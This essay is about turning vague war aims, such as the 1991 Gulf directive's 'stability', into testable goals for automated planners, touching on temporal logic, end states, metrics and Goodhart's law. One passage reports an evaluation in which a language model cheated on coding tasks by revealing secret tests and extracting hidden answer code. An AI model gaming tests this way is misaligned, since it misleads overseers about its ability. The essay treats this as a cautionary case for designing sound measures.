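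A plan could also include replacing Iraq's leaders without any trigger. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. War Plan in Iraq* (September 1990) cites military planners who said a Joint Chiefs of Staff targeting review had concluded that the most effective way to drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait would be massive air strikes to kill Saddam and wreck his capacity for war. In that plan his death was a way, whereas paragraph 10 makes his removal an end. Paragraph 10 doesn't prohibit removing him before a trigger occurs, so a planner with *K* as its goal could choose to do so on the first day. An encoder who wants the leadership left alone until then has to write that as a separate constraint.

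### Why leaders write vaguely

Many vague phrases are useful to the people who write them, though some result from haste. Eisenberg, a scholar of organizational communication, argued in 1984 that clarity is not a sensible standard for judging how effective people in organizations are. *The co-presence of clarity and ambiguity in strategic corporate communication* quotes a passage in which he wrote that individuals have "multiple, often conflicting goals" and try to satisfy them rather than maximize any one. Ambiguity helps them do this, partly by promoting what he called "unified diversity."

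Coalitions depend on wording that members with different views can all support. UN Security Council Resolution 678 authorized "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. *Hope Not a Policy* explains that this included the use of force. Because the phrase does not mention force, a government uneasy about war could support it more readily than an order to attack. *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) follows a single ambiguous strategic goal over time. It identifies four rhetorical positions, each interpreting the goal differently depending on whether a group was asserting its own interests or accommodating wider ones. An encoder who asks only one coalition member what the goal means will therefore get an interpretation that other members may not share.

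Domestic politics can keep leaders from giving any guidance at all. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes 2016), a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports a former official's account of President George W. Bush agonizing over whether to intervene to stop the killing in Darfur. His military advisers refused to discuss options until they had a formal tasking. Civilian officials never issued one because they assumed it would leak to the press at once.

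Leaders also want to keep their options open. Bush said so openly in the 1991 directive, ending paragraph 10 with his wish "to preserve the option of authorizing additional punitive actions against Iraq." In the Syrian civil war, the same wish had much worse consequences. According to Davidson and colleagues, the National Security Council never formally expressed an intent to intervene, and White House officials were reluctant to choose a course of action because they would have had to give up some control to the agencies carrying it out. The Pentagon kept its crisis planning process running for two years, during which many of its options became unworkable because the political conditions they were based on no longer existed.

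Hiding plans from the enemy is a good reason to keep public statements vague. A government prepared to fight for only 30 days won't say so, because the enemy would then know how long to hold out. That reason is weaker for a secret document, and the 1991 directive states several limits explicitly, including the restriction to conventional forces and respect for Iraq's borders. It leaves out when the war would start, which Bush would "determine and communicate" later through command channels. Secrecy is a plausible motive, but he may not have decided yet. An encoder who has only the public text should find out whether a more exact one exists.

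Leaders may also keep guidance vague to avoid blame. One former official told Davidson and colleagues that civilians sometimes engage in "hiding behind the skirts of the military," by which he meant presenting one adviser's hypothetical option as an endorsement by the whole military. Precise aims also make failure easier to see. In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts answers ten critiques of the idea that strategy is practicable, yet he concludes that the chances of successfully implementing any particular strategy are weak at best. A leader who agrees has reason to announce an aim broad enough that partial success won't look like failure.

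Finally, leaders may not yet know what they want. Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy who might start by ranking every related value, such as full employment, reasonable business profits, the protection of small savings and the prevention of a stock market crash. Lindblom thought that officials rarely work this way. In the method he called muddling through, means and ends are not distinct. According to the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a policy usually counts as good under this method when analysts agree on it without agreeing on the objective it serves. If Lindblom is right, an encoder who asks for the objective first may be asking for something that doesn't exist until the government has compared some actual plans.

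General Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw the same habit in Washington. He described elected officials as "hard-wired to ask for options first and then reverse-engineer objectives," and the military as hard-wired to do the opposite. Davidson described the mutual frustration between presidents and their military advisers in *Civil-Military Friction and Presidential Decision Making* (2013). Her later paper with Brooking and Fernandes calls the problem a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because officers need an end state before they plan, and the president can't choose one without knowing the costs and risks of reaching it. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) also says that political leaders almost always need this information.

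### The officers' complaint

Officers object that vague guidance passes the hard decision to whoever has to act next, often a member of the military.

Davidson and colleagues describe how General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces in the Gulf War, entered the cease-fire negotiations without clear guidance from the White House or diplomatic instructions from the State Department. No senior civilian official was present. Among other concessions, he let the Iraqi army keep flying helicopters, which inadvertently enabled it to kill thousands of Shia and Kurdish rebels. His decision had an obvious bearing on the security and stability of the Gulf, but nobody had told him what security and stability required.

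American officers had been asking for clear ends since Vietnam. In 1984, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger made clearly defined political and military objectives one of six prerequisites for using force, and Colin Powell later worked these principles into joint doctrine. Officers kept asking through the next wars. A National Defense University team that studied the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan found senior officers, civilian officials and even the president in "dysfunctional struggles" (NDU Press, 2020).

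The officers are right about the consequences of vagueness, but waiting for a clear end state often fails. In the late 1990s, according to James Steinberg, then deputy national security advisor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not want to provide options against al-Qaeda and other terrorist groups. The Clinton administration largely handed the task to the CIA, which works under different legal limits. By avoiding setting policy, the officers lost their influence over it. A former national security advisor asked Davidson and her colleagues why officers would want to sit and wait for guidance from a civilian who has never seen combat. Davidson and her colleagues recommend a repeated exchange in which rough options and provisional aims improve each other.

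How much harm vagueness does also depends on where it occurs. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (2018), a case study of a cooperative, found that vague job descriptions made key positions dysfunctional and led to a crisis, while vague bylaws let members reinterpret the organization's goals and make the changes that kept it solvent. A cooperative is very different from a coalition at war, but the same contrast appeared in 1991. The vagueness of paragraph 2 let Bush decide when to stop, but the lack of instructions for the cease-fire talks left policy to Schwarzkopf. Everyone could see that he had made that decision. When an encoder settles the meaning of "stability," the decision may end up in code that no official reads.

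### One reading, several readings, or a question

An encoder faced with a vague clause can pick one reading, keep a set of readings, or send the clause back to its author. Picking one is quickest. The Heritage Foundation's wartime paper *Ending the War and Winning the Peace in the Persian Gulf* held that destroying Iraq's military capability would help achieve Bush's broader objective of security and stability. One could also argue that a stable Gulf needed an Iraq strong enough to hold together. Either reading fits the fourth purpose, though writing an exact test for either is a further problem.

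Suppose that the staff is considering three plans. The invented figures give the probability that each plan brings about stability under each reading:

| Share of the Iraqi army to destroy | Reading 1: Iraq is too weak to attack its neighbors | Reading 2: Iraq is strong enough to hold together |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Half | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Nearly all | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An encoder who picks reading 1 gets a plan to destroy nearly all of the army, with a 0.9 chance of success. If the government meant reading 2, that plan's true chance of success is 0.2.

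Keeping both readings leads to a different plan. Let *p* be the probability that the government intends reading 1. Destroying a quarter of the army succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*, destroying half with probability 0.7, and destroying nearly all with probability 0.2 + 0.7*p*. Destroying half is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.33 and 0.71, so the encoder doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*. A planner that considers only the worst case also chooses half.

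If the answer is reliable, sending the clause back for clarification raises the probability of success to 0.9, whatever the answer is. If the two readings are equally likely, asking raises that probability by 0.2 on average, so the staff should ask unless the delay would lower it by more than that.

The calculation omits the political harm that asking can do, which depends on why the clause is vague. If members of a coalition support the same words because they read them differently, an official request to choose one reading could break the coalition. The encoder does better to keep the full set of readings and ask the members separately what theirs are. If leaders want to keep their options open, the planner can favor plans that postpone the choice, for instance by destroying a quarter of the army first and leaving the rest for later.

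When leaders don't yet know what they want, it is better to send the clause back with two or three plans based on different readings and ask which one they prefer, because asking them to define stability is unlikely to help. Dempsey took a similar approach to Syria. More than two years into the crisis planning, as Congress called for real options, he outlined five in a short public letter, each with its own end state, costs and risks. Davidson and colleagues think the letter was the clear document many civilians had been waiting for, and that similar rough options could help leaders decide whether to act at all.

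Each way of handling vague guidance can fail differently. If the planner adopts a single reading and it is wrong, the error is hard to detect from inside the specification, because the planner reports success while the government says this isn't what it wanted. Planning for a set of readings can produce a compromise that suits nobody. If destroying half of the army had a 0.4 chance of success under both readings, a worst-case planner would still choose it, although it would probably fail whatever the government meant. If the planner asks too many questions, events overtake the options, as happened over Syria.

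A staff can find some of these errors early by running the planner once for each reading. If the plan stays the same, the vagueness doesn't affect this decision and the staff doesn't need to ask anyone about it. If the plan changes, the staff knows which words to ask the government about. The same test works for conditional aims. In January 1991 a staff could have set the oil-field trigger to true, shown Bush the resulting plan for replacing Iraq's leadership, and asked whether he wanted it. If he had said no, the encoder could have removed the clause or replaced it with an instruction to ask him again if the wells burned.

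## The end state as a testable condition

Even if Bush had told an encoder what he meant by stability, someone would still have had to turn his answer into a condition that events in the Gulf would either meet or not meet. Military doctrine puts such conditions in the end state, but planners use separate sets for the nation, the armed forces and the end of the operation.

### National end state, military end state and termination criteria

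The national strategic end state is the president's vision of the political, economic, informational and military conditions in the region when operations conclude. The military end state normally marks the point at which the president no longer needs force as the main way to achieve the remaining national objectives. Termination criteria are the standards an operation must meet before it can end, and the president or the secretary of defense approves them.

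Reilly illustrates the three with an invented war in which a country called Vulpecula threatens its neighbor Auriga:

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| National end state | Peace and security restored in the region; UN resolutions carried out in full; Auriga's sovereignty and territory preserved |
| Military end state | Auriga secure; conditions safe for humanitarian aid; no threat of armed conflict to the region; no threat from weapons of mass destruction |
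| Termination criteria | Prewar borders intact; aid moving without interruption by armed attacks; Vulpecula unable to mount an offensive; its weapons of mass destruction eliminated |

Conditions lower in the table are easier to check but cover less. All the termination criteria could be met on the day a civil war begins in Auriga, and the region would still not be at peace. The belief that meeting the criteria will produce the national end state is the kind of causal theory Meiser wants strategists to write down. Even the criteria have gaps, such as "without interruption", which needs a time period because aid could move freely one week and stop the next.

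The timing of these conditions is also a problem for a machine planner, which needs its goal before it starts to search. According to Reilly, termination criteria usually become clear only after the staff has war-gamed its courses of action, and they remain drafts until leaders order the fighting to stop. He suggests using the conditions of the military end state in the meantime. Whoever encodes the goal can do the same, provided that someone reruns the planner when the criteria change.

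Reilly's account of 1991 shows how the choice of conditions affects when a planner would stop. He gives the national end state on 15 January as the destruction of Iraq's offensive military capability and of its capability to produce and use weapons of mass destruction, the withdrawal from Kuwait, and the return of Kuwait's government. The directive that Bush signed that day lists four purposes, which are the withdrawal, the return of Kuwait's government, the protection of American citizens and the stability of the Gulf. It doesn't include Reilly's first two conditions among them, and Reilly omits its last two. A planner with Reilly's list as its goal condition would have had to continue the war until Iraq could no longer produce weapons of mass destruction, and UN inspectors were still working on that years after the cease-fire.

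Reilly advises planners to question unclear objectives. "Reduce weapons of mass destruction" could mean destroying a certain percentage of them or ending the enemy's ability to make any. "Halt enemy forces" could mean stopping their advance or exhausting them until they can't attack again. A test for either objective needs a number or a threshold, and many such tests also need a date.

### "Eventually" and "always"

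The goal condition of a classical planner applies only to the last state of a plan. Temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced into the checking of programs in 1977, can express conditions on the whole sequence of states. Two of its operators matter most here. For a condition *p* and a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on:

- "eventually *p*," written ◇*p*, is true if *p* holds in at least one of the states
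- "always *p*," written □*p*, is true if *p* holds in every one of them

A version of PDDL written for a planning competition in 2006 has keywords for both.

One of Reilly's historical examples needs both operators. When the Mongols invaded Vietnam in 1287, the Vietnamese wanted their regime to survive and the Mongols to leave. Survival is an "always" goal, because the regime could not fall even for a day, while the Mongols' departure is an "eventually" goal that could wait. The Vietnamese commander, Tran Hung Dao, retreated and drew the invaders into country where their cavalry was of little use. In April 1288 he trapped their fleet on iron-tipped stakes in the Bach Dang River as the tide went out. An "always" goal of keeping the Mongols off Vietnamese soil would have ruled out his plan.

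Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait is also an "eventually" goal, but "eventually" alone is too weak. If the Iraqi army left on Monday and came back on Tuesday, the goal would still count as met because the condition had been true once. The encoder can combine the operators into ◇□*p*, "eventually always," which requires a moment after which no Iraqi soldier is ever in Kuwait again. The stability of the Gulf is an "always" goal that starts at the end of the war and has no finishing point.

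This difference determines what anyone can know when the fighting ends. A single observation can confirm an "eventually" goal, but without a deadline no observation can refute it, since the Iraqis might still leave tomorrow. A single invasion refutes an "always" goal, but no number of peaceful years confirms it. Bush could therefore verify the withdrawal in 1991, but he could only judge that stability was likely enough, and American aircraft went on patrolling Iraqi airspace until 2003.

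The war in Afghanistan acquired an "always" goal within weeks. By Reilly's account, President George W. Bush's stated goals on 20 September 2001 were to destroy terrorist training camps, capture al-Qaeda's leaders and end terrorist activities in Afghanistan. By 7 October, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld had added several objectives, among them preventing terrorists from using the country as a safe haven. Unlike destroying a camp, prevention is a task troops can't finish, and American forces stayed for almost 20 years.

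An "always" goal without a time limit causes trouble for a planner too. Suppose that the yearly chance of a new war in the Gulf is 2 percent after plan A and 4 percent after plan B (both figures are invented). The probability of unbroken peace is then:

| Period | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 years | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0 |

Plan A is clearly better, but a planner that maximizes the probability of peace forever scores both plans zero and cannot rank one above the other. If the goal is peace for five or 20 years, it picks A.

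If the planner's calculation stops after five years, "eventually always" is true whenever the condition holds on the last day, because the calculation includes no later days. A plan that left Iraqi forces in Kuwait for five years and removed them on the last day would pass. The encoder therefore needs to specify a deadline as well as a period, for example that Iraqi forces leave within 60 days and stay out until the end of year five. Trouble in year six still wouldn't count, so someone in the government should choose the period with that limit in mind.

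### Two tests for a stable Gulf

Someone encoding the directive could defend at least two tests of its stability clause. I call them the border test and the bloodshed test, and I invented their thresholds for illustration.

Border test: in the five years after the cease-fire, no Gulf state ever invades another.

The bloodshed test is met if political violence between or within the Gulf states kills no more than 1,000 people in any 12 months of the five years after the cease-fire.

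The border test fits the opening of the directive, where the White House calls access to Persian Gulf oil and the security of key friendly states vital to US national security. Iraq had threatened both by crossing a border. The fourth purpose supports the bloodshed test because it includes stability as well as security. If security means safety from invasion, stability presumably means something more, plausibly order inside the states.

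Suppose that Iraq's army stays behind its own border for five years but kills thousands of rebels at home in the first few months. This outcome passes the border test and fails the bloodshed test. It resembles what happened in 1991, after Schwarzkopf let the Iraqi army keep flying its helicopters. The border test would have given a planner no reason to ground the helicopters, but the bloodshed test would have, provided the planner's model predicted the uprisings.

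A quick annexation that met little resistance would pass the bloodshed test but fail the border test, so the bloodshed test isn't always the stricter of the two. An encoder could require both, but no available plan may pass both. Weights would then determine how much of one to give up for the other.

### The case against end states

Several military writers think the concept of an end state is itself flawed and that better wording won't fix it. Their most common objection is that politics doesn't stop. In *End State*, a paper for the US Air Force's war college, Monk (2017) cites Clausewitz's remark that a defeated state may see the outcome as a passing evil that it can later remedy by political means. Monk accepts that planning backward from an end state works for landing in Normandy or pushing an army out of Kuwait, but he objects to using it for theater strategy, the continuing management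 of a whole region, where no victory is possible and the campaign never ends.

*In Search of the Holy Grail* (Tira, 2017) argues from Israel's experience that most wars produce neither a "state" nor an "end." Israel and Egypt were in conflict from 1948 until at least the late 1970s, and each war was only part of a longer process that also involved the superpowers, the oil crisis and changes of leadership. In the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli forces encircled Egypt's Third Army and reached the roads to Cairo, yet the war began a process that returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt and strengthened Egypt politically. Tira treats the Falklands War as a rare exception, because removing the Argentine army from the islands also preserved British sovereignty over them. Even there, Britain has kept a garrison, because sovereignty is an "always" goal, one that must be maintained indefinitely.

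The critics also object that a fixed end state obscures other people's choices. Monk describes planning as a formula in which achieving a list of objectives is supposed to produce the end state, with no allowance for how the adversary reacts. *The “End State” Fallacy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, accepts that the United States and its allies need to look beyond tactical victory in Afghanistan and the Middle East, but argues that they cannot control the end state. Rich Ganske, an Air Force officer, adds in The Strategy Bridge's *Counter Terrorism, Continuing Advantage, and a Broader Theory of Victory* that specific end states make it harder to adapt to a threat that keeps changing.

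Finally, an end state requires soldiers to reach a final outcome, which policy can't provide. Ganske relies on the strategist Everett Dolman, who says that tacticians try to bring events to a conclusion and then go home, while strategists can never finish because the state they serve goes on. Davis (2016), in *The End of End State*, traces most of the US military's strategic vocabulary to the tactical level of war. He writes that political leaders need ambiguity and flexibility, while military planners try to "plan away" ambiguity. He wants the Defense Department to change its vocabulary instead of expecting politicians to adopt it.

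Temporal operators solve part of this problem. The complaint that politics doesn't stop is largely about writing a government's "always" goal as an "eventually" goal, which an encoder can correct. Ganske's example is the 2011 US counterterrorism strategy, whose eight "end states" he says are not end states. They include protecting the American people, which is plainly an "always" goal. But the operators don't help with the adversary's choices. A condition such as "Iraq never invades again" depends on what Iraqis decide, and a planner can estimate its probability only with a model of them.

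### What an end state is good for

Defenders of the end state argue first that it gives planning focus. The joint planning manual, in a passage that Davis quotes to criticize it, has planning begin with the end state because this provides "a unifying purpose around which actions and resources are focused." In the Hoover Institution's *Think Before You Act* (2016), General James Mattis and the defense scholar Kori Schake call for a clearly defined political end state at the start of every military campaign, and give the expulsion of Iraq from Kuwait as one example. Watson, in *reiterating tell me how it ends*, adds that leaders who begin with the result they want are more likely to consider instruments other than force.

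Tira's account of Israel's offensive in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09 supports the defenders better than most of their own examples do. The government's stated aims included "a better security situation" for Israelis living near Gaza. Tira counts at least five end states that fit this phrase, each calling for a different use of force. To deter Hamas without an agreement, the army would have made a large, quick raid and left. To get a cease-fire agreement from Hamas, it would have closed in gradually on Gaza City. To stop arms smuggling by occupation, it would have advanced to the Egyptian border and stayed. Nobody chose among the end states in time. By Tira's account, the campaign applied general pressure and ended with an Egyptian arrangement against smuggling that no line of operation had aimed at.

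An end state also limits the effort. New America's *Defining Endless Wars* criticizes the United States for fighting al-Qaeda, ISIS and other jihadist groups with little or no coherent explanation of how these wars could end. President Obama had a similar worry in 2009, when the Pentagon offered him three troop levels for Afghanistan. "We don't have an end state," he said, and he called the plan too open-ended. Monk uses the episode to argue that leaders need options framed as desired effects and not as end states, but the words he quotes suggest that Obama wanted an end state.

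The defenders are right about operations, where even Ganske considers end states paramount. A planner told to seek "continuing advantage" would never have a reason to stop, and neither would one that followed Moltke's rule of aiming as high as the means allow. But the critics are right about national aims, because somebody has to maintain most of them for as long as the government cares about them. It makes sense to write termination criteria as "eventually" conditions that observers can confirm at the time, and to state separately who maintains the "always" conditions after the troops leave.

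### Directions, ranges and several futures

Tira would replace the end state with two modest questions. The first is what minimal military criterion would allow the campaign to end, and why meeting it would persuade the enemy to stop as well. The second is which political trend, or "ensuing vector," the campaign can strengthen. He argues that no campaign Israel could bear would change Lebanon's basic condition, but that one might reduce the appetite of Lebanon's Shiites for another confrontation.

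Formally, a direction compares a quantity at two dates. If *x*(*t*) measures that appetite, the condition is that *x* is lower two years after the war than it was before. Even the smallest drop satisfies this, so an encoder could require a minimum drop or give the planner more credit for a larger one. A direction alone doesn't specify when the planner should stop, which is why Tira's separate criterion for ending the campaign is necessary. The condition should also compare *x* with what it would have been without the war. Otherwise, if Shiite support for fighting was already falling, a campaign that had no effect would still meet the condition.

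Monk proposes a range of acceptable outcomes and would have planners settle for "good enough." Ordinary machine planning already works much like this, because many states can satisfy a goal condition, which leaves open every fact it doesn't mention. The range only has to be explicit. For instance, a government might accept Gulf oil exports of at least 80 percent of their prewar level, and always staying within that range would then be a proper maintenance goal. Deciding where the range ends is the hard part, because a planner treats 80 percent as success and 79 percent as failure.

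In *Grand Strategy in the Afghan, Pakistan, and Iraq Wars*, Anthony Cordesman, a longtime analyst at CSIS, recommends preparing for several futures by examining the four most likely outcomes of each conflict. A planner can test each plan against all four and prefer one that copes tolerably with any of them. This helps the planner allow for the enemy's choices, but it requires a standard for what counts as coping. Cordesman (2015) also wants such a standard, insisting in *Boots on the Ground* that a strategy needs clearly defined goals, milestones and metrics to measure success.

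### From conditions to measures

A staff cannot measure "stability" directly, so it uses measures of effectiveness, which are indicators of whether a desired condition is coming about. Doctrine distinguishes them from measures of performance, which record whether units carried out their tasks. In the campaign against Iraq's supply lines, the number of bridges down was a measure of performance, and the tonnage of supplies reaching the army in Kuwait each day was a measure of effectiveness. The number of bridges down could rise without reducing the tonnage, because the Iraqis could lay a pontoon bridge overnight. Reilly writes that commanders can assess an operation by its effects if those effects correctly describe the achievement of the objective. Most failures of campaign measurement come from using effects that do not.

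In Vietnam, General William Westmoreland pursued attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and the obvious measure was the body count. Officers whose careers depended on it had reason to inflate it, and reports counted dead civilians as guerrillas. Even an accurate count would have been a poor measure of progress, because the enemy could often control its losses by choosing when to fight, and North Vietnam's leaders were prepared to lose far more men than the Americans expected. From 1967, American advisers also gave thousands of hamlets monthly letter grades for security and development. Headquarters could combine these grades into one national percentage, which hid how differently advisers judged and how little some of them could see of the hamlets they graded.

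Battles were no better as a measure. War Room (2026) notes that the United States lost no major battle of the war, and attributes its failure to a strategy that never established defined and feasible outcomes. On this view, the staffs had plenty of measures but no defined end state to measure progress toward.

In Afghanistan, a favorite indicator of progress was the size of the Afghan army and police. Their payrolls included "ghost soldiers," who had deserted or never existed and whose pay went to their commanders. In the summer of 2021, American officials still spoke of a force of about 300,000, which collapsed within weeks. Even an accurate headcount would not have shown how many soldiers and police were willing to fight for the government.

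### What a strong optimizer does to a weak measure

The staffs in Vietnam and Afghanistan were at least trying to learn whether they were winning, but a planner given the indicator as its goal has no other aim. Suppose an encoder counts the Republican Guards as finished "as an effective fighting force" once each division has lost half its tanks. Air strikes on abandoned tanks then count as much as strikes on crewed ones, and are safer. A planner could meet that condition while the divisions kept their best crews and equipment.

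More search makes this more likely. As an illustration, suppose that honest plans score up to 80 on some measure and are worth what they score. One plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the measure, scores 100 and is worth nothing. A planner that examines *n* plans at random and picks the highest score chooses a worthless plan with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Plans examined | Probability of choosing a worthless plan |
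|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 5,000 | 99 percent |

A staff that compares three courses of action will rarely come across the flaw in the measure, but a program that compares thousands will usually find it, and the flaw will then determine which course the program picks. The measure is equally bad in both cases, and only the amount of search differs. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

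Current language models exploit flaws of this kind. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

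METR's result depended on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. The estimate of more than 270 hours therefore reflects the scoring more than the model's ability. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also admits instances of cheating in its own documentation, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6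 Sol sets a coding record*.

These were coding tasks with automatic scoring. A war has no scoring program for a planner to break into, but a staff that used a language model to develop campaign plans would probably test them in a simulation first, and simulations have bugs. For example, a plan might win only because simulated tanks needed no fuel at night, and the staff would have to read it closely to notice.

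Staffs can use several indicators and keep a few of them out of the planner's goal as a check, although Sol's extraction of hidden tests suggests that a capable model may find those too. They can also state which methods don't count. METR believes the exact wording of task instructions affects how often models cheat. People who gain nothing from a high score should collect the data, which was seldom the case with body counts.

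The encoder can also treat the indicators as evidence for a condition that a person has to judge. Under paragraph 12 of the 1991 directive, for example, operations end only when the president determines that the purposes have been met. A planner could still mislead him through its reports, so he also needs reports that it didn't write.

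## Breaking aims into objectives and lines of effort

An end state such as "all Iraqi forces out of Kuwait" has a good test, but a bomber squadron can't carry it out as an order, so a staff breaks the aim down until every unit has work it knows how to do. *JP 3-0*, the US doctrine for joint operations, orders the levels so that tasks create effects, effects achieve objectives, and objectives attain the end state. On paper, the result looks like a tree with the aim at the top.

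### Strategies to tasks

The best-known American method for drawing such trees, strategies-to-tasks, began as a way to win arguments in Congress. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general who later joined the research organization RAND, describes its origin in a memoir RAND published in 2008. Around 1970, Senator Barry Goldwater wanted to defend the AWACS radar aircraft on the Senate floor, but the Air Force sent him a paper late, and it was full of performance figures and development milestones. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee dropped AWACS and two other Air Force programs from the defense bill in a single day to deny an opponent of the program an easy win.

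Kent told the chief of staff that the case for a system should come from the people who would fight with it, and he got the job of making it. His colonels wrote papers that tied each system to the strategy it served. The one on AWACS bore the title "Supremacy in the Air on the Central Front" and didn't name the aircraft until the second or third paragraph. As Kent remembers it, all three programs were back in the bill within three weeks. He illustrates the method with an example from the Cold War:

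| Level | Kent's example |
|---|---|
| National security objective | Deter and defeat Soviet aggression on the Central Front in Europe |
| Strategy | Forward defense, which halts an invasion near the border between the two Germanys |
| Operational objective | Delay, damage or destroy the Soviet follow-on forces crossing Poland and East Germany |
| Military task | Drop bridges |
| Operational concept | Equip attack aircraft with laser-guided bombs |

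Reading down the table shows how each level will be achieved, and reading up shows why the bombs are needed. An advocate needs only the upward reading, which shows that the bombs are relevant to the Cold War. A planner also has to know whether the bombs and everything else at the same level are enough to achieve the level above, and a single chain can't show that.

*A Framework for Enhancing Operational Capabilities* (1991), by Kent and Simons, turned the chain into a hierarchy that runs from the goals of the US Constitution down to the functions of individual weapons. Kent and Simons observe that a plan at one level defines the objectives of the level below. Once the national leadership chooses to defend Western Europe at the border, for example, control of the air becomes an objective for the regional commander, who then plans how to get it. David Thaler, in a 1993 RAND report on the method,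 calls it a framework for linking means and ends. Kent and Simons believe that planners who have worked from the top down can also "integrate upward," from completed tasks to achieved objectives.

Kent and Simons don't give a program enough information to infer from completed tasks that an objective has been met. Under the objective of suppressing enemy air sorties, they list six tasks: crater the runways, mine the operating surfaces, disrupt the base's infrastructure, damage aircraft in the open, damage aircraft in shelters, and pin down takeoffs. A commander rarely needs all six. While the runways are closed, the aircraft in shelters don't matter. Kent and Simons let the commander decide how much effort each task deserves, but a program has to be told whether "and" or "or" connects the tasks.

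Kent's defense of the C-5A, a large transport and one of the three programs, is a case of "and." Critics in the Senate wanted to rely on commercial aircraft instead of buying more C-5s. Kent's analysts replied that only the C-5 could carry the tanks and other outsized equipment of a mechanized division. If the whole division was to arrive together, a larger commercial fleet would require more C-5s, even if the commercial aircraft were free.

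The Air Force adopted its own versions of strategies-to-tasks after 1993. Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007), in *A Strategies-to-Tasks Framework for Planning and Executing Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR)*, proposed adding relative utilities to the tree so that a staff could link each reconnaissance target to the commander's objectives and see how much it mattered. Lewis, Pirnie and colleagues (1999), in *Defining a Common Planning Framework for the Air Force*, describe an attempt to base planning across the whole Air Force on the method. They report that the proposed planning areas proved confusing and that the Air Force chose not to implement the framework.

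### Lines of effort in doctrine

A tree shows dependencies but not the order of the work. Staffs add the order with lines of effort, which grew out of lines of operation when *JP 3-0* extended that concept to "logical lines." A *JP 5-0* definition reproduced in the online dictionary Multitran includes cause and effect as well as purpose. On a briefing slide, each line is an arrow from the present through a row of intermediate objectives to a condition of the end state. A campaign usually has several lines, such as security, governance and essential services.

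In *Realizing Operational Planning and Assessment in the Twenty-First-Century Air Operations Center*, Thompson (2013) treats a line of effort as a causal chain and gives its links two labels. An "enabling" objective is a milestone on the way to an end-state condition, while a "contributory" one is a final effect that the condition requires. Thompson, a retired Royal Air Force officer, also complains that the most common planning terms, including "operational objective" and "tactical task," have no formal definition. He wrote a lexicon and a fixed syntax for plans so that software could extract their meaning.

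His reason was that, as far as he knew, no command software in use connected a mission with its objective, its target and the things it was supposed to affect. Air operations centers had to add officers, nicknamed "football carriers," to keep each day's missions consistent with the commander's intent from planning through assessment.

Lines of effort and objectives also divide up the same work differently. *Planning for Action* (Kem, 2012), a campaign planning handbook for the US Army's staff college, maps the lines of effort for northern Iraq to the operational objectives there. One task can serve both a line and an objective on another line. Reopening a courthouse, for instance, might support the rule of law and also weaken an insurgency that runs its own courts. A task with two parents doesn't fit in a strict tree, but a program can easily store it in a network.

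### A tree for the Iraqi withdrawal

The White House's 1991 directive has two levels that could form a tree, with four purposes in paragraph 2 and six missions in paragraph 3 "to achieve the above purposes." The missions range from defending Saudi Arabia to destroying Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, but the directive doesn't specify which mission serves which purpose.

The mission to eliminate the Republican Guard shows why an encoder needs to know which objective a mission serves. If it serves the withdrawal from Kuwait, because the Guard is the reserve that could counterattack, it ends once Kuwait is free, but if it serves the stability of the Gulf, it continues. Much of the Guard escaped. Iraq left Kuwait anyway, and Guard units helped crush the uprisings that followed.

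A staff that wanted to force the withdrawal without a ground war might have drawn this tree, which is an illustration and not a historical plan:

```
AIM  All Iraqi forces leave Kuwait (paragraph 2a)

  1  Coalition aircraft fly freely over Kuwait and southern Iraq
       effect  air defense sites lose contact with their commanders
       task    bomb the control centers of the Kari system (3d)

  2  The Iraqi army in Kuwait runs short of supplies
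       effect  fewer trucks arrive from the north
       task    cut the bridges on the supply roads

  3  The Republican Guards cannot come to the army's aid
       effect  their divisions lose the ability to move together
       task    bomb their tanks and transport (3e)

  4  The coalition stays together
       effect  Israel stays out of the war (7)
       task    hunt for missile launchers (3b)
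```

The staff joins the four conditions with "and" because it thinks it needs all of them. Its theory is that an army without air cover, supplies or hope of rescue, facing a united coalition, will go home. The whole plan depends on this theory, but it is not in the tree.

### Hierarchical task networks

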